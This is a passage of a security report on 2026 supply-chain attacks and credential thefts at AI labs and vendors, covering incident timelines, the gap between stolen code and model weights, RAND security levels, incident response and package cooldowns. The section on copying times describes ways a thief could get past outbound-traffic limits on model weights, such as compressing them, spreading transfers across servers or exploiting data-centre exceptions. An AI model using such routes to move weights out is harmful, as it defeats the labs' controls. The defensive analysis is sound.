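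Mistral gave its customers more precise information than OpenAI did. It listed every poisoned package version and explained how to check for it, which was urgent because its packages had exposed customers to malware. OpenAI's customers faced a less direct danger, a fake application with a genuine signature, and OpenAI explained that risk in detail in its statement.

OpenAI disclosed the access to its repositories in its first statement, whereas Mistral's advisory did not mention the codebase management system. Neither company gave enough detail for an outsider to work out how much an attacker could have read.

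The apparent lack of a sale is modest evidence in OpenAI's favour. TeamPCP quickly advertised what it said it had taken from Mistral and GitHub, and OpenAI's code would presumably have been at least as easy to promote. But a private buyer might have asked for silence, and a seller has little reason to advertise stolen credentials that still work.

### Incidents at other AI developers

The most similar case at another large AI developer is the theft from Meta's GitHub repositories, reported in October 2026, though it is less clear whether the stolen credentials came from an infostealer.

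Anthropic also leaked source code that spring, though no attacker was involved. On March 31, the day OpenAI's pipeline ran the malicious Axios package, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* that the company had accidentally released the source code of Claude Code. Days earlier, Anthropic had accidentally revealed an upcoming model called Mythos.

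SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that in April, members of an online forum gained access to that model, Claude Mythos Preview, using the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. They used the model regularly and supported their account with screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the contractor's environment or affected its own systems.

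The group located the model by combining the contractor's credentials with details from a breach at Mercor, a startup that recruits people to train AI systems. Nobody needed to infect an Anthropic employee's computer. Mon Guide Finance lists Mercor among the companies that TeamPCP's attacks reached indirectly. If this was the same breach, TeamPCP's attacks helped the group find a restricted model at a lab that TeamPCP had not broken into.

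## What stolen code exposes, and how far it is from the model weights

No public evidence shows that the attackers behind the spring 2026 thefts reached any lab's model weights. A repository token would not normally have given them the weights. GitHub rejects ordinary files larger than 100 MB, and the weights of a large model take up thousands of times as much space, so labs keep them in cloud storage or on the training cluster. But code is valuable to a thief in itself, and it can help them find a way to the weights.

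### Four kinds of loss

The most direct loss is knowledge, because a lab's code and notes can show how it trains its models, which experiments failed and what it plans to try next. A thief needs only a token with read access to copy all this. But Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report for the US research institute RAND, that a stolen training recipe is useful only to someone with enough computing power, data and engineers to carry it out. A criminal without these can still sell the recipe to someone who has them.

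Passwords and keys left in the code may give a thief access to systems that the stolen token could not reach. To be useful, they must still be valid, work from outside the company's network and have useful permissions. The AWS key in npm's repositories met all three conditions in 2022, but CrowdSec's one working key could only send messages. Even without a working key, a thief can often find the names of a company's servers and storage areas in configuration files and use them to decide where to look next.

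An attacker may also want to change the lab's software or pass off malware as the lab's own. Changing the software requires a token with write access and usually someone's approval. Plumb explains that companies can have GitHub require reviews and automatic checks before anyone merges a change, although these controls don't limit what an account can read. The Hacktron researchers could propose a change to OpenAI's monorepo but did not test whether they could get one merged. An attacker can sometimes avoid review by hijacking the release pipeline, as happened at TanStack. To impersonate the lab, an attacker needs a signing certificate, the certificate's password if the lab has encrypted it, and a way to get the fake application to users, such as an advertisement. The main victims of impersonation would be the lab's customers.

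Copying the weights takes the most additional access. The thief has to get from the repository to the system that stores the weights, using an account with permission to read the files. The thief then has to move terabytes out before anyone stops the transfer. If the lab encrypts the files, the thief also needs the key.

Using stolen weights is comparatively easy. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 TB. Twenty-five processors with 80 GB of memory each could just hold it, and a thief could rent the somewhat larger number needed to run it. As Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note, the thief has a working model immediately, without doing any research, and the weights may reveal some of the methods behind them. The stolen code might also include the program that runs the model.

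### OpenAI's single repository

How much a thief learns from one stolen token depends on how the company divides its code. Five people told Reuters, in a report AsiaOne republished in November 2026, that OpenAI's monorepo left even sensitive projects open to anyone with access to the code. Some employees had warned before ChatGPT came out in late 2022 that weak controls would let outsiders, even foreign governments, easily learn sensitive details of the company's technology.

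The monorepo was dense and complicated, which may once have put some attackers off. Finding the valuable parts of a huge stolen repository used to take specialists and a lot of time, but a thief can now have AI agents search the copy.

OpenAI replied that the monorepo contains neither the weights nor other critical details of its models, and that it keeps much of its most sensitive work elsewhere.

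The reply is clear about the weights but less clear about methods. OpenAI said only that "much of" its most sensitive work is outside the monorepo, so some of it may be inside. "Critical" is also OpenAI's own judgement, and a setting it considers minor could still save a competitor weeks of experiments. The two accounts may also describe different periods, since one of Reuters' sources agreed with OpenAI that the company had since restricted access to sensitive work.

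Separate repositories also give less protection if an employee's AI tools can search across them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that internal coding and research assistants may show people information they aren't authorised to see. A court filing described by AsiaOne alleges that an OpenAI engineer, arrested in October on a charge of planting a recording device, used an AI tool for employees to find internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. An outsider with a stolen session for the same tool might be able to run the same searches.

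### How long copying takes

The files that someone offered as Mistral's code came to about 5 GB, or 40 billion bits. At 100 megabits a second, a thief could copy them in 400 seconds, which is under seven minutes. The 2 TB of weights in the earlier example come to 16 trillion bits and would take 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. The weights are 400 times as large, so they take 400 times as long at any speed:

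| Outgoing speed | 5 GB of code | 2 TB of weights |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 gigabit a second | 40 seconds | 4.4 hours |
| 100 megabits a second | 6 minutes 40 seconds | 44 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | 67 minutes | 18.5 days |
| 1 megabit a second | 11 hours | 185 days |

A lab can use this difference by limiting how fast data may leave the systems that hold its weights, as Anthropic has said it does. A thief could copy the weights overnight at a gigabit a second, but at 10 megabits a second the transfer would take more than two weeks, giving the lab time to notice it and cut it off. Because the limit only slows the thief, it helps only if the lab monitors outgoing transfers.

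The same limit protects code much less. To make copying 5 GB take 18.5 days, the lab would have to slow the connection to 25 kilobits a second, which is about half the speed of an old dial-up modem and too slow for engineers to work. The most valuable parts of the code may also be very small. A 20-kilobyte file of training settings would take less than a fifth of a second to copy, even at the slowest speed in the table.

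Where the data is stored also affects how well a limit on outgoing traffic works. Servers that run a model mostly send out text, which takes up very little space. Suppose one server produces 2,000 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, at four bytes each. It would need about eight years to send 2 TB, so the lab could set a very low limit without affecting its customers. Code, however, has to travel to laptops and build pipelines all day. If the lab keeps its code on GitHub, a thief with an access token can download it from GitHub's servers without going through the lab's network, so a limit on the lab's own outgoing traffic has no effect on the theft.

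Limits on traffic can fail for weights too. A thief with enough control over the servers could compress the weights to half a byte per parameter, with some loss of quality. The resulting 500 GB would take 11 hours to send at 100 megabits a second. The thief could also spread the copying over many machines. A thousand servers like the one in the example would together send out 2 TB of ordinary text in about three days, so a large lab also has to control where its servers may send data. Labs sometimes need to move weights between data centres, and a thief could try to exploit the exception that allows this. Traffic limits also don't stop someone from carrying the weights out of the building on a 2 TB drive.

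### RAND's security levels

In 2024, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues published a RAND report that set out how a lab could protect its weights against different attackers. It identified 38 distinct ways to attack, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. It also defined five security levels, each named SL and a number, according to the strongest attacker that a system at that level should be able to stop. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce the definitions, which in short are:

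| Level | Attacker the system should stop | Approximate effort behind one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy opportunities | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
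| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The insiders considered at SL3 have far smaller budgets than the crime syndicates, but they already have access. The definition of SL5 is more cautious than the others, because it requires only that someone could "plausibly" claim the system would stop most such operations.

The attackers of May 2026 probably belong around the second or third row. They were skilled, but a worm spreads the work of one attack over hundreds of victims, so they may have spent little effort on any single lab. At a RAND workshop in May 2025, 20 specialists judged that even the weakest class of attacker could exploit exposed credentials or compromise the software supply chain. These ratings are expert opinion, not test results, but the events of 2026 fit them well.

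One of the most relevant measures against infostealers is the SL2 requirement that weights stay on servers and never on laptops. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but expected labs to move them entirely into data centres. An intruder on such a laptop would not have to break into the cluster to reach the weights.

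The 2024 report dealt with weights, and in July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the levels to what they call algorithmic insights, the methods and know-how that improve AI systems. They kept the five classes of attacker and listed 44 ways to attack. Six of these were new, including risks from former employees and getting staff to reveal information in conversation. A lab can confine its weights to a few servers, but its methods are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads.

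They therefore mainly recommend dividing up the knowledge so that no single theft exposes all of it. At the second level, staff share sensitive research only with the teams that need it. The third level adds formal compartments, and the fourth separates them with encryption. A lab can choose different levels for different assets, such as the fourth for its weights and the second for its methods. OpenAI's monorepo, as Reuters' sources described it, would have fallen short of the second level for any sensitive research it contained.

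More recent work has focused on the highest security level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first version of a standard for protecting AI data centres against the most capable states. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo argues that market forces alone will not solve the problem, even though labs have strong reasons to protect their intellectual property. Will DePue, who left OpenAI's research staff in April 2026, offered one explanation in a post quoted by AsiaOne, writing that competition is so intense that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

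### Does code matter if the weights are safe?

Stealing a lab's code arguably does little harm as long as the weights are not stolen too. The weights are a finished model, but anyone with only the code would still have to spend a great deal of money on training, which the usual buyer on a criminal forum cannot do. On this view, the thefts of May 2026 were embarrassing but did not shrink the labs' lead by much.

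Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that recent growth in what models can do has come mainly from algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that get more capability out of the same amount of computation. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. If methods account for most of the gains, a rival who copies them could close much of the gap without obtaining the weights.

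Researchers have tried to measure how fast methods improve, and their estimates differ widely:

- Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a roughly threefold gain in efficiency each year between 2012 and 2023.
- *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts the gain at about sixfold a year.
- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds a gain of between 16 and 60 times a year from 2023 to 2025.

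MIRI's figure is so much higher partly because it tracks the cheapest model to reach a level of capability that others may have reached already, and because it includes training done after the initial training on text.

For example, a competitor whose methods are a year behind might need $300 million of computing to match a lab's newest model. Using the lab's methods would cut the cost to $100 million if efficiency triples each year, or to $50 million if it grows sixfold. This assumes that the competitor could use everything in the code immediately, which is optimistic.

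Methods for the later stage of training may be the most useful to a thief. Radar Digital reports Kaplan's comparison of Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet. After the first stage, called pretraining, the three models predicted text almost equally well, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. Kaplan attributes the difference to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets feedback on its answers. Similarly, OpenAI's o3 scored 149 on this index and GPT-4.5 scored 137, although GPT-4.5 had the better pretraining result. These comparisons are approximate because the companies measure pretraining differently and the test settings differed.

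A thief could try such methods on a model that anyone can download, without paying for pretraining. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues single out these methods because they are relatively cheap to apply and could help even small teams improve public models. However, large-scale reinforcement learning still takes a lot of computing and a good supply of practice tasks.

Some of what counts as algorithmic progress comes from better data, so Kaplan's statement does not establish that a copied repository contains most of a lab's advantage. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of published training recipes and public data sets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The data sets themselves are usually too large for a code repository, so a limit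 on outgoing traffic would help protect them as it protects weights, but the programs that select and clean the data are ordinary code. Each experiment used about 10<sup>19</sup> operations, a ten-millionth of 10<sup>26</sup>, and the results may not reflect what the unpublished methods of large labs can do.

The value of stolen code also depends on the buyer's computing power. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many methods help little in a small training run but a lot in a big one. In an example with invented numbers, the same technique makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. Stolen code would then be worth much more to a company with a huge cluster than to a start-up. Kaplan also calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research,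 so the statement about algorithms is no reason to think that code alone is enough.

#### Published research and staff moves

Another objection is that rivals can learn most of these methods without stealing anything. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post, traces large gains to two ideas that researchers published openly. One is the Transformer, the design from 2017 on which today's language models are built. The other, from 2022, is the "Chinchilla" rule for balancing a model's size against the amount of data it learns from. (The rule it replaced is named after Kaplan.)

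People also take ideas with them when they change jobs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list former employees among the risks that even the weakest attackers could exploit. Their workshop participants said that an idea as compact as the Transformer's could leak through an overheard phone call. A rival with enough money can legally hire the person who had the idea, and so also gain the skill to develop it further.

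This objection is strong for the ideas of 2017 and 2022 but weaker for recent ones, because labs now keep more to themselves. Anthropic has not disclosed which new algorithms went into each Claude model or how much each contributed, according to *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026), an article in Taiwan's Liberty Times (自由時報). Anthropic also let METR, an outside evaluator, study how much AI was speeding up its research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This is some evidence that Anthropic thinks its unpublished work would help rivals, although a company loses little by removing too much.

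A departing researcher cannot remember tens of thousands of lines of code. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider large, complicated systems harder to steal than simple ideas for this reason, but someone with a repository token can copy such a system in minutes. Stolen code is therefore most useful for the details that are hardest to get by hiring researchers, namely the exact settings, the tools and the record of what failed. A rival who already employs people with the right ideas might save months by stealing them.

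Fast progress also makes stolen methods go out of date. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a lab's newest methods would be about 2.4 times as efficient as the stolen ones after six months. Stolen weights age too, since the thief has only one model while the lab moves on to the next. But a capable rival can build on stolen methods in every later model, so they may stay useful longer than the weights.

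The argument that stolen code matters little is therefore more convincing when a criminal gang holds the code than when it reaches a well-funded lab or a state with its own data centres. A gang can sell to either, but it may not know what its files are worth. The seller who offered Mistral's supposed training code asked for $25,000, a tiny fraction of what a real advantage in training could save a large competitor. The low price may mean that the files contained little of value, or that the seller couldn't tell what they were worth.

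## Containing a theft once it is found

A company that finds an infostealer on an engineer's laptop can't get back what the thief has copied, but it can make the stolen credentials useless before anyone uses them to get into more systems. The usual steps are to isolate the device, end the engineer's sessions, revoke and replace every secret the malware could have reached, freeze software releases, search the logs and rebuild the machine. OpenAI reported taking most of these steps in May 2026 in response to an attack that also hit Grafana Labs. Grafana responded within hours but missed one credential, and its code was stolen three days later.

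### The order of the response

Responders first disconnect the infected computer from the network so that the malware can't send out more data or spread. Companies can usually do this remotely through their laptop management software. The computer should stay switched on, because shutting it down would erase any evidence in its memory, as Marinho (2026) advises in *Don't Revoke That Token Yet*, an article for the security training organisation SANS.

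Isolating the device doesn't stop a thief from using tokens already copied from it, so the company also has to end the engineer's sessions. Ending the single sign-on session may not be enough, because any sessions the thief has already started in the company's chat or code systems can continue. OpenAI cancelled user sessions and isolated the affected devices and "identities". Isolating the identities presumably means that it suspended the two employees' accounts or restricted what they could open.

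The next step is to replace each stolen secret with a new one (rotation) and invalidate the old one (revocation). If a company issues a new key but forgets to disable the old one, the thief's copy still works. SOCRadar traces the March 2026 attack on LiteLLM to a credential that had been rotated but not fully revoked.

The secrets to replace include those on the laptop and any others they give access to. For example, a GitHub token may give access to a repository that contains a cloud key, which may unlock a vault of more keys. OpenAI replaced all the credentials in the affected repositories, although it had confirmed the theft of only a limited number. This was sensible because a thief can search a copied repository for keys without leaving a trace in the victim's logs.

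Responders should create replacement secrets on a clean computer, or the malware may copy those too. Marinho would first revoke npm publishing tokens, to stop the worm from spreading, and then GitHub, cloud and pipeline credentials.

The company also needs to pause software releases, because if the thief has changed the code or the pipeline, the next release could deliver that change to customers. OpenAI temporarily restricted the workflows that deploy its code and checked its published software for unauthorised changes. A pause also delays legitimate fixes, so companies may exempt urgent ones, as Grafana did.

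Responders need to start searching the logs early, even though the usual list of steps puts this late, because GitHub's cloning records expire after seven days. The search may also uncover more stolen secrets, which responders then have to revoke.

Marinho recommends rebuilding any machine that ran the malware, because deleting the known malicious files may leave unknown ones behind. The worm also adds files to repositories, and these could reinfect a rebuilt laptop unless they are removed.

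### A trap for responders

The May malware made it dangerous to revoke a stolen token too early. It installed a monitor that checked every 60 seconds, for 24 hours, whether GitHub still accepted the token. According to Infinum's *When Revoking a Token Wipes a Machine*, if GitHub rejected the token during that time, the monitor deleted the user's home directory, which contains their documents, projects and settings. When the victim's GitHub account belonged to no organisation, the malware also published the stolen data with a warning that revoking the token would wipe the owner's computer.

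Infinum, a software company, first told all its engineers on Slack not to revoke tokens or stop suspicious programs until the security team had checked their machines. The team then scanned every laptop through the company's device management system, which was faster and safer than asking engineers to look for themselves. It planned to isolate any infected machine and copy its contents as evidence before replacing credentials, but it found no infected machines.

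Snyk's *Removing Malware with GitHub Token Deadman Switch* (2026), a video for responders, also recommends disabling the monitor before replacing the credentials. The August worm had a similar monitor, but it ran instructions that the attackers supplied and could change remotely. Marinho points out that responders therefore couldn't know in advance what revoking the credentials would trigger.

The trap makes revoking the token risky, but the thief can keep using the token until the company revokes it. Isolating the laptop removes much of this difficulty, because the monitor reacts when GitHub rejects the token, and a computer with no network connection never receives the rejection. By this reasoning, a company could isolate the laptop and revoke the token minutes later, as long as nobody reconnected the laptop with the monitor still running. Marinho still recommends removing the monitor before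 revoking the token, which is safer if the company may have missed a second infected machine with the same token.

An AI lab might reasonably accept the loss of one engineer's home directory if a thief were copying its repositories, since most of the engineer's finished work is in those repositories. But deletion of the directory could also destroy evidence of which other secrets the malware had taken.

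OpenAI's statement does not mention the trap. It lists isolation before credential replacement, which is the right order for this malware, but the list may not be chronological.

These decisions are hard to make for the first time during an attack. After a contractor exposed government credentials on GitHub, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had to write its response plan while responding to the incident, as Constantin reported in *The US agency that defends federal networks did not have its own* (2026).

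### Why OpenAI waited to revoke its certificate

OpenAI left one exposed credential, its macOS signing certificate, partly usable for a month. It began re-releasing all its applications with new certificates. On May 13, it told Mac users to update by June 12, when it planned to fully revoke the old certificate.

Revoking the old certificate immediately would have affected genuine applications as well as fakes. OpenAI warned that macOS might block new downloads and first-time launches of anything signed with it. Some people who couldn't open ChatGPT would presumably have searched the web for another installer, and many infostealer infections start that way. The delay gave users time to update from inside the application instead.

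OpenAI acted at once to block new notarizations under the old certificate, so Macs would by default refuse to open a fake ChatGPT app that a thief had newly signed with that certificate.

The remaining risk was that users would override the refusal. An attacker could use a fake download page to tell them to ignore the warning, and a genuine OpenAI signature might reassure anyone who inspected the application. To limit this risk, OpenAI reviewed past notarizations, found no unexpected ones, and worked with its partners to watch for misuse. It said it would revoke the certificate early if it saw malicious activity, and warned users not to install its applications from advertisements, emails or file-sharing links.

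The decision to wait seems reasonable for Macs. Someone who can persuade a user to dismiss a security warning may not need OpenAI's signature, so the certificate would have added fairly little to an attack. But the case for waiting depended on the block working and the review having caught anything a thief had already notarized.

The argument is weaker for Windows, which doesn't require notarization. OpenAI said that Windows users did not need to act, but did not say when it would revoke the exposed Windows certificate or what would stop a fake application signed with it. iPhone users faced less risk, since nearly all of them get their applications from Apple's App Store.

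### Grafana Labs and the missed credential

Grafana Labs publishes most of its monitoring software as open source but keeps internal tools and some features of its cloud service in private repositories. Infosecurity Magazine's *Grafana Labs Says Code Breach Stemmed from TanStack Attack* reports that the company's build pipeline automatically installed a poisoned TanStack package. The malware ran on Grafana's build machines at 19:21 UTC on May 11, about a minute after the first poisoned packages reached npm.

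The company noticed the malware that day and replaced many of its GitHub tokens. It believed it had replaced every credential involved. The main events that followed come from Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026):

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| May 14, 07:21 | An attacker makes a first malicious code change through an automated account, grafana-delivery-bot |
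| May 14, 13:28 | The attacker starts copying repositories |
| May 15, 20:57 | Extortionists publish a ransom demand |
| May 16, 08:30 | Grafana's security team learns of the demand |
| May 16, 17:39 | Grafana confirms the break-in |
| May 16, 19:33 | Grafana finishes suspending or replacing the credentials it knows to be affected |
| May 16, 21:10 | Grafana finishes suspending every application connected to its GitHub account |
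| May 17, 16:52 | Grafana identifies the cause |
| May 17, 23:23 | Grafana confirms that it has replaced or suspended the last credential the attacker might have reached |
| May 18, 03:08 | Grafana begins a freeze on all non-critical code changes and releases |
| May 26, 10:58 | Grafana begins lifting the freeze |
| June 18 | Mandiant completes an independent investigation |

Grafana Labs (2026) explained in a May 19 update that it had left one GitHub workflow's token valid because it wrongly judged that the malware had not compromised the workflow. An attacker first used the token 60 hours after the infection and went on to copy all of the company's repositories.

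Grafana's security team learned of the theft from the ransom demand, 43 hours after the copying began. Grafana refused to pay, citing the FBI's position that payment does not guarantee that criminals will do what they promised.

Grafana's second response was much broader than its first. It suspended all its GitHub applications almost 20 hours before it worked out how the attacker got in. Suspending them all interrupts a lot of useful automation, but it doesn't depend on correctly guessing which parts of the system the malware reached.

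The clean-up took weeks. Engineers scanned 1,200 repositories, audited 280 GitHub applications and completed 1,500 security reviews of code changes, along with 2,300 more in one critical repository. Before work could resume in a repository, they had to review it fully and switch it to short-lived credentials with narrow permissions. They found that the stolen files included business contacts and email addresses as well as code.

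Mandiant searched Grafana's logs and found "no evidence of code tampering or repository poisoning" in Grafana's public organisations or in the production repositories delivered to users. Grafana also found no unauthorised access to customers' production systems. Its broader statement that its code "was not altered" is harder to reconcile with its own timeline, which includes malicious changes that staff reversed on May 17. The attacker probably made those changes to run harmful workflows in internal repositories, which would be consistent with Mandiant's narrower statement.

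On May 13, when OpenAI reported no follow-on access, Grafana still thought it had contained the same attack. It had missed a token, which the attacker first used the next morning.

### LiteLLM and the key from May

LiteLLM's staff had already decided to revoke the key that led to the company's October 2026 compromise. On May 27, someone at the company published a settings file in a public repository, exposing the master key to an internal server that ran AI agents. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) reports that staff quickly overwrote the change and noted that the exposed keys needed revoking, but that nobody revoked the master key.

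An attacker used the key on October 10, 136 days later. The server's agents needed a GitHub token to propose code changes, and staff had given them one that belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. The token gave access to every repository, and such tokens also skip the extra confirmation that GitHub normally requires from an owner before sensitive changes.

That evening, the attacker added instructions to temporary copies of LiteLLM's code that made its build pipelines send out their secrets. These included GitHub tokens belonging to two engineers who could approve changes. The attacker deleted the records of these runs within minutes, according to The Hacker News. LiteLLM apparently noticed nothing for 11 days. The security company Socket later found traces of the runs, as Zanki reported in *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain*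 (2026).

On October 21, the attacker used the owner's token to switch off protections and redirect the release pipeline to a lookalike repository. The attacker then started a release with one engineer's stolen token and approved it with another. LiteLLM normally required approval from an account tied to a physical device in its office, but it had relaxed that rule earlier in the week to release updates more often. Keeping the rule might not have helped, since an owner could have removed it.

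The malicious version reached PyPI at about 11:40 UTC. An outside researcher reported it at 12:06, and LiteLLM learned of the problem shortly before 13:00. PyPI blocked the package at 13:23. The poisoned Docker images stayed up until 14:20, partly because staff had to wake the people who could remove them.

Users had little time to protect themselves. The package was downloaded about 49,000 times, and the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials within four and a half hours of the upload, according to Wiz researchers cited in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). Build pipelines may download the same package many times, so the number of downloads isn't a count of victims. No organisation had publicly confirmed a resulting breach by October 26.

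LiteLLM responded far more aggressively than it had in May. On the first day, before it knew how the attacker had obtained the tokens, it removed all but one unaffected user from its GitHub organisation, according to The Hacker News' *LiteLLM Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Delivering Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (2026). It then set out to revoke every token for its internal systems and suppliers, including those it didn't think the attacker could have reached. On October 23, it also replaced the key that signs its Docker images.

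LiteLLM later acknowledged that some of its first-day statements about the attack were inaccurate or incomplete. Early findings are often wrong, which is a good reason to revoke more credentials than they seem to require.

### Why secrets get missed

A thief may need only one working secret, so a nearly complete rotation can still fail. Suppose a company has to replace 500 secrets and has a 99% chance of finding each one. It will miss five on average, and its chance of finding them all is only about 0.7%. Even with a 99.9% chance per secret, its chance of finding them all is only about 61%. These figures are invented and assume that each search is independent, but they show how a careful company like Grafana could miss a token.

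Many secrets aren't on any list. After a breach in August 2026, Zeabur, which hosts applications, replaced its credentials but missed administrator tokens that had no expiry date and had been in use since January 2024. In October, an attacker used leaked internal credentials to read about 3.2 million customer settings records, which often contain passwords and API keys. *Your suppliers hold copies of your keys* (Heaton, 2026) reports that Zeabur is closing by the end of the year. It was one of six suppliers that told customers about leaked secrets within a week. A company may therefore have to replace keys stored on its suppliers' systems, where its own search won't find them.

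Since September 2026, companies on GitHub's enterprise plan have been able to export a list of the SSH keys and tokens that give access to their code (Smith, 2026, *GitHub Gives Enterprises a Full Count of Who Holds the Keys*). The list would probably have included the owner's token at LiteLLM, but not the leaked master key, which belonged to a different system.

Secrets can also remain in a repository's history. Rewriting that history, as LiteLLM did, doesn't invalidate an exposed password or erase copies that other people have made. Responders have to search every old version for secrets and check which ones still work, which could take a lot of work in a repository as large as OpenAI's monorepo. OpenAI did not say whether the "all credentials" it replaced included those in the full history.

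Secrets can also stay valid after the people who created them have left, as happened at CrowdSec. Promptly disabling a former employee's account can break a program that still depends on that person's token. At LiteLLM, for example, closing the token owner's account would have stopped the agents from proposing changes.

Fear of breaking something may explain why many known leaks go unfixed. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding exposed secrets, reported that 64% of the valid secrets it found in 2022 still worked in January 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Credential Remediation Is Slow When You Don’t Know What Will Break* (2026). Revoking an old key may cause an outage that day, while leaving it active might never cause any trouble.

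## Preventive measures and how well they work

Replacing every exposed secret after a theft is so hard that even Grafana Labs, which responded within hours, missed one. Preventive measures try to keep malware off the engineer's machine or make what it copies less useful. There seem to be no published studies comparing infections at companies with and without these measures. Most of the evidence comes from checking each measure against past attacks.

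### Waiting before installing new package versions

A minimum release age, also called a cooldown, makes a package manager install the newest version that has been public for at least a set time. The delay gives other people time to find malware in a new version and the registry time to remove it.

In most of the recent attacks with public timelines, they needed only a few hours. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* also cites the September 2025 attack on chalk, debug and about a dozen other npm packages, which together have more than 2 billion downloads a week.

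| Malicious release | Time until removal | Would a one-day wait have worked? | A three-day wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nx build tools, August 2025 | 4 hours | Yes | Yes |
| chalk, debug and others, September 2025 | About 2 hours | Yes | Yes |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | About 40 minutes | Yes | Yes |
| Axios, March 2026 | About 3 hours | Yes | Yes |
| TanStack, May 2026 | Several hours, though researchers reported it after 30 minutes | Very probably | Yes |
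| Mistral's npm packages, May 2026 | 3 hours 8 minutes | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral's Python package, May 2026 | About 3 hours | Yes | Yes |
| Nx Console editor extension, May 2026 | 18 minutes | Only if it covered extensions | Only if it covered extensions |
| LiteLLM's Python package, October 2026 | 1 hour 43 minutes | Yes | Yes |

A one-day wait would therefore probably have prevented the infections that led to both OpenAI incidents and to the thefts from Grafana Labs and CrowdSec. Adventures in Nodeland, a blog about JavaScript development, makes the same point about OpenAI. The wait has to apply to build machines as well as laptops, since Grafana's infection began in its pipeline.

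A three-day wait would not have stopped any attack in these cases that a one-day wait let through. The longer wait mainly allows more time to detect malware that appears on a Friday night or in a package that few people watch.

Reviews of more attacks suggest that some malware lasts longer. *Package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports that the developer William Woodruff examined ten supply chain attacks and found that eight had a window of less than a week. GitHub chose a three-day wait after reviewing 21 widely reported incidents and concluding that a wait could have filtered out most of the short-lived malicious releases. Tassio (2026), a doctoral student at the University of Kansas, combined detection times from GitHub's advisory database with npm download figures and recommends eight days. GitHub's sample may point to a shorter wait because widely reported attacks tend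 to involve popular packages, which many people watch.

These studies measure how long malware stayed available, not how many infections were prevented, and they include only malware that somebody found. As GitHub acknowledges, a waiting period does little against a backdoor that stays dormant for weeks, and attackers could respond to longer waits by making their malware start later.

### How many projects wait, and how the setting fails

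Few projects set a waiting period for package updates while it was optional. In *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) found that 1,462 of the 10,000 most popular repositories on GitHub had a working configuration for Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing package updates. Between July 2025 and April 2026, 135 of these (9%) set a waiting period, most often seven days, and none had dropped it entirely by the end of the study. More than half of the adoptions motivated purely by security followed a warning from an automated checking tool.

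In July 2026 GitHub made a three-day wait the default in Dependabot, which will probably have a much larger effect on uptake. But this covers only the updates that Dependabot proposes. When an engineer types an install command, her package manager determines which versions she can install, and package managers have different defaults. Since April 2026, pnpm, an alternative to npm, has by default blocked versions less than 24 hours old. Recent versions of Yarn, another alternative, block versions less than three days old, according to the University of Cambridge's *Use package managers securely*. npm has offered a wait since February 2026, but it is off by default, as the blogger Robert points out.

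A setting that delays the installation of new packages can also fail to take effect. *This week in package management* (Nesbitt, 2026) describes a contributor who had set a minimum package age but was running a version of pnpm too old to recognise the setting. pnpm ignored it without a warning and installed a malicious package that was 77 minutes old. Tanaka and colleagues found a repository whose owners had mistyped the setting's name, so installations were not delayed. At OpenAI, the setting had not yet reached the two infected devices. A company can check for all three problems by trying to install a harmless package published that day.

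Nesbitt also reports that an attacker can bypass Dependabot's wait by controlling the date attached to a version. npm's registry records publication times itself, so a wait based on those times should be harder to bypass.

### Who finds the malware if everyone waits?

One objection to waiting three days before installing a new package is that somebody has to install a malicious package before anyone can discover it. If every company waited, the discovery might come three days later.

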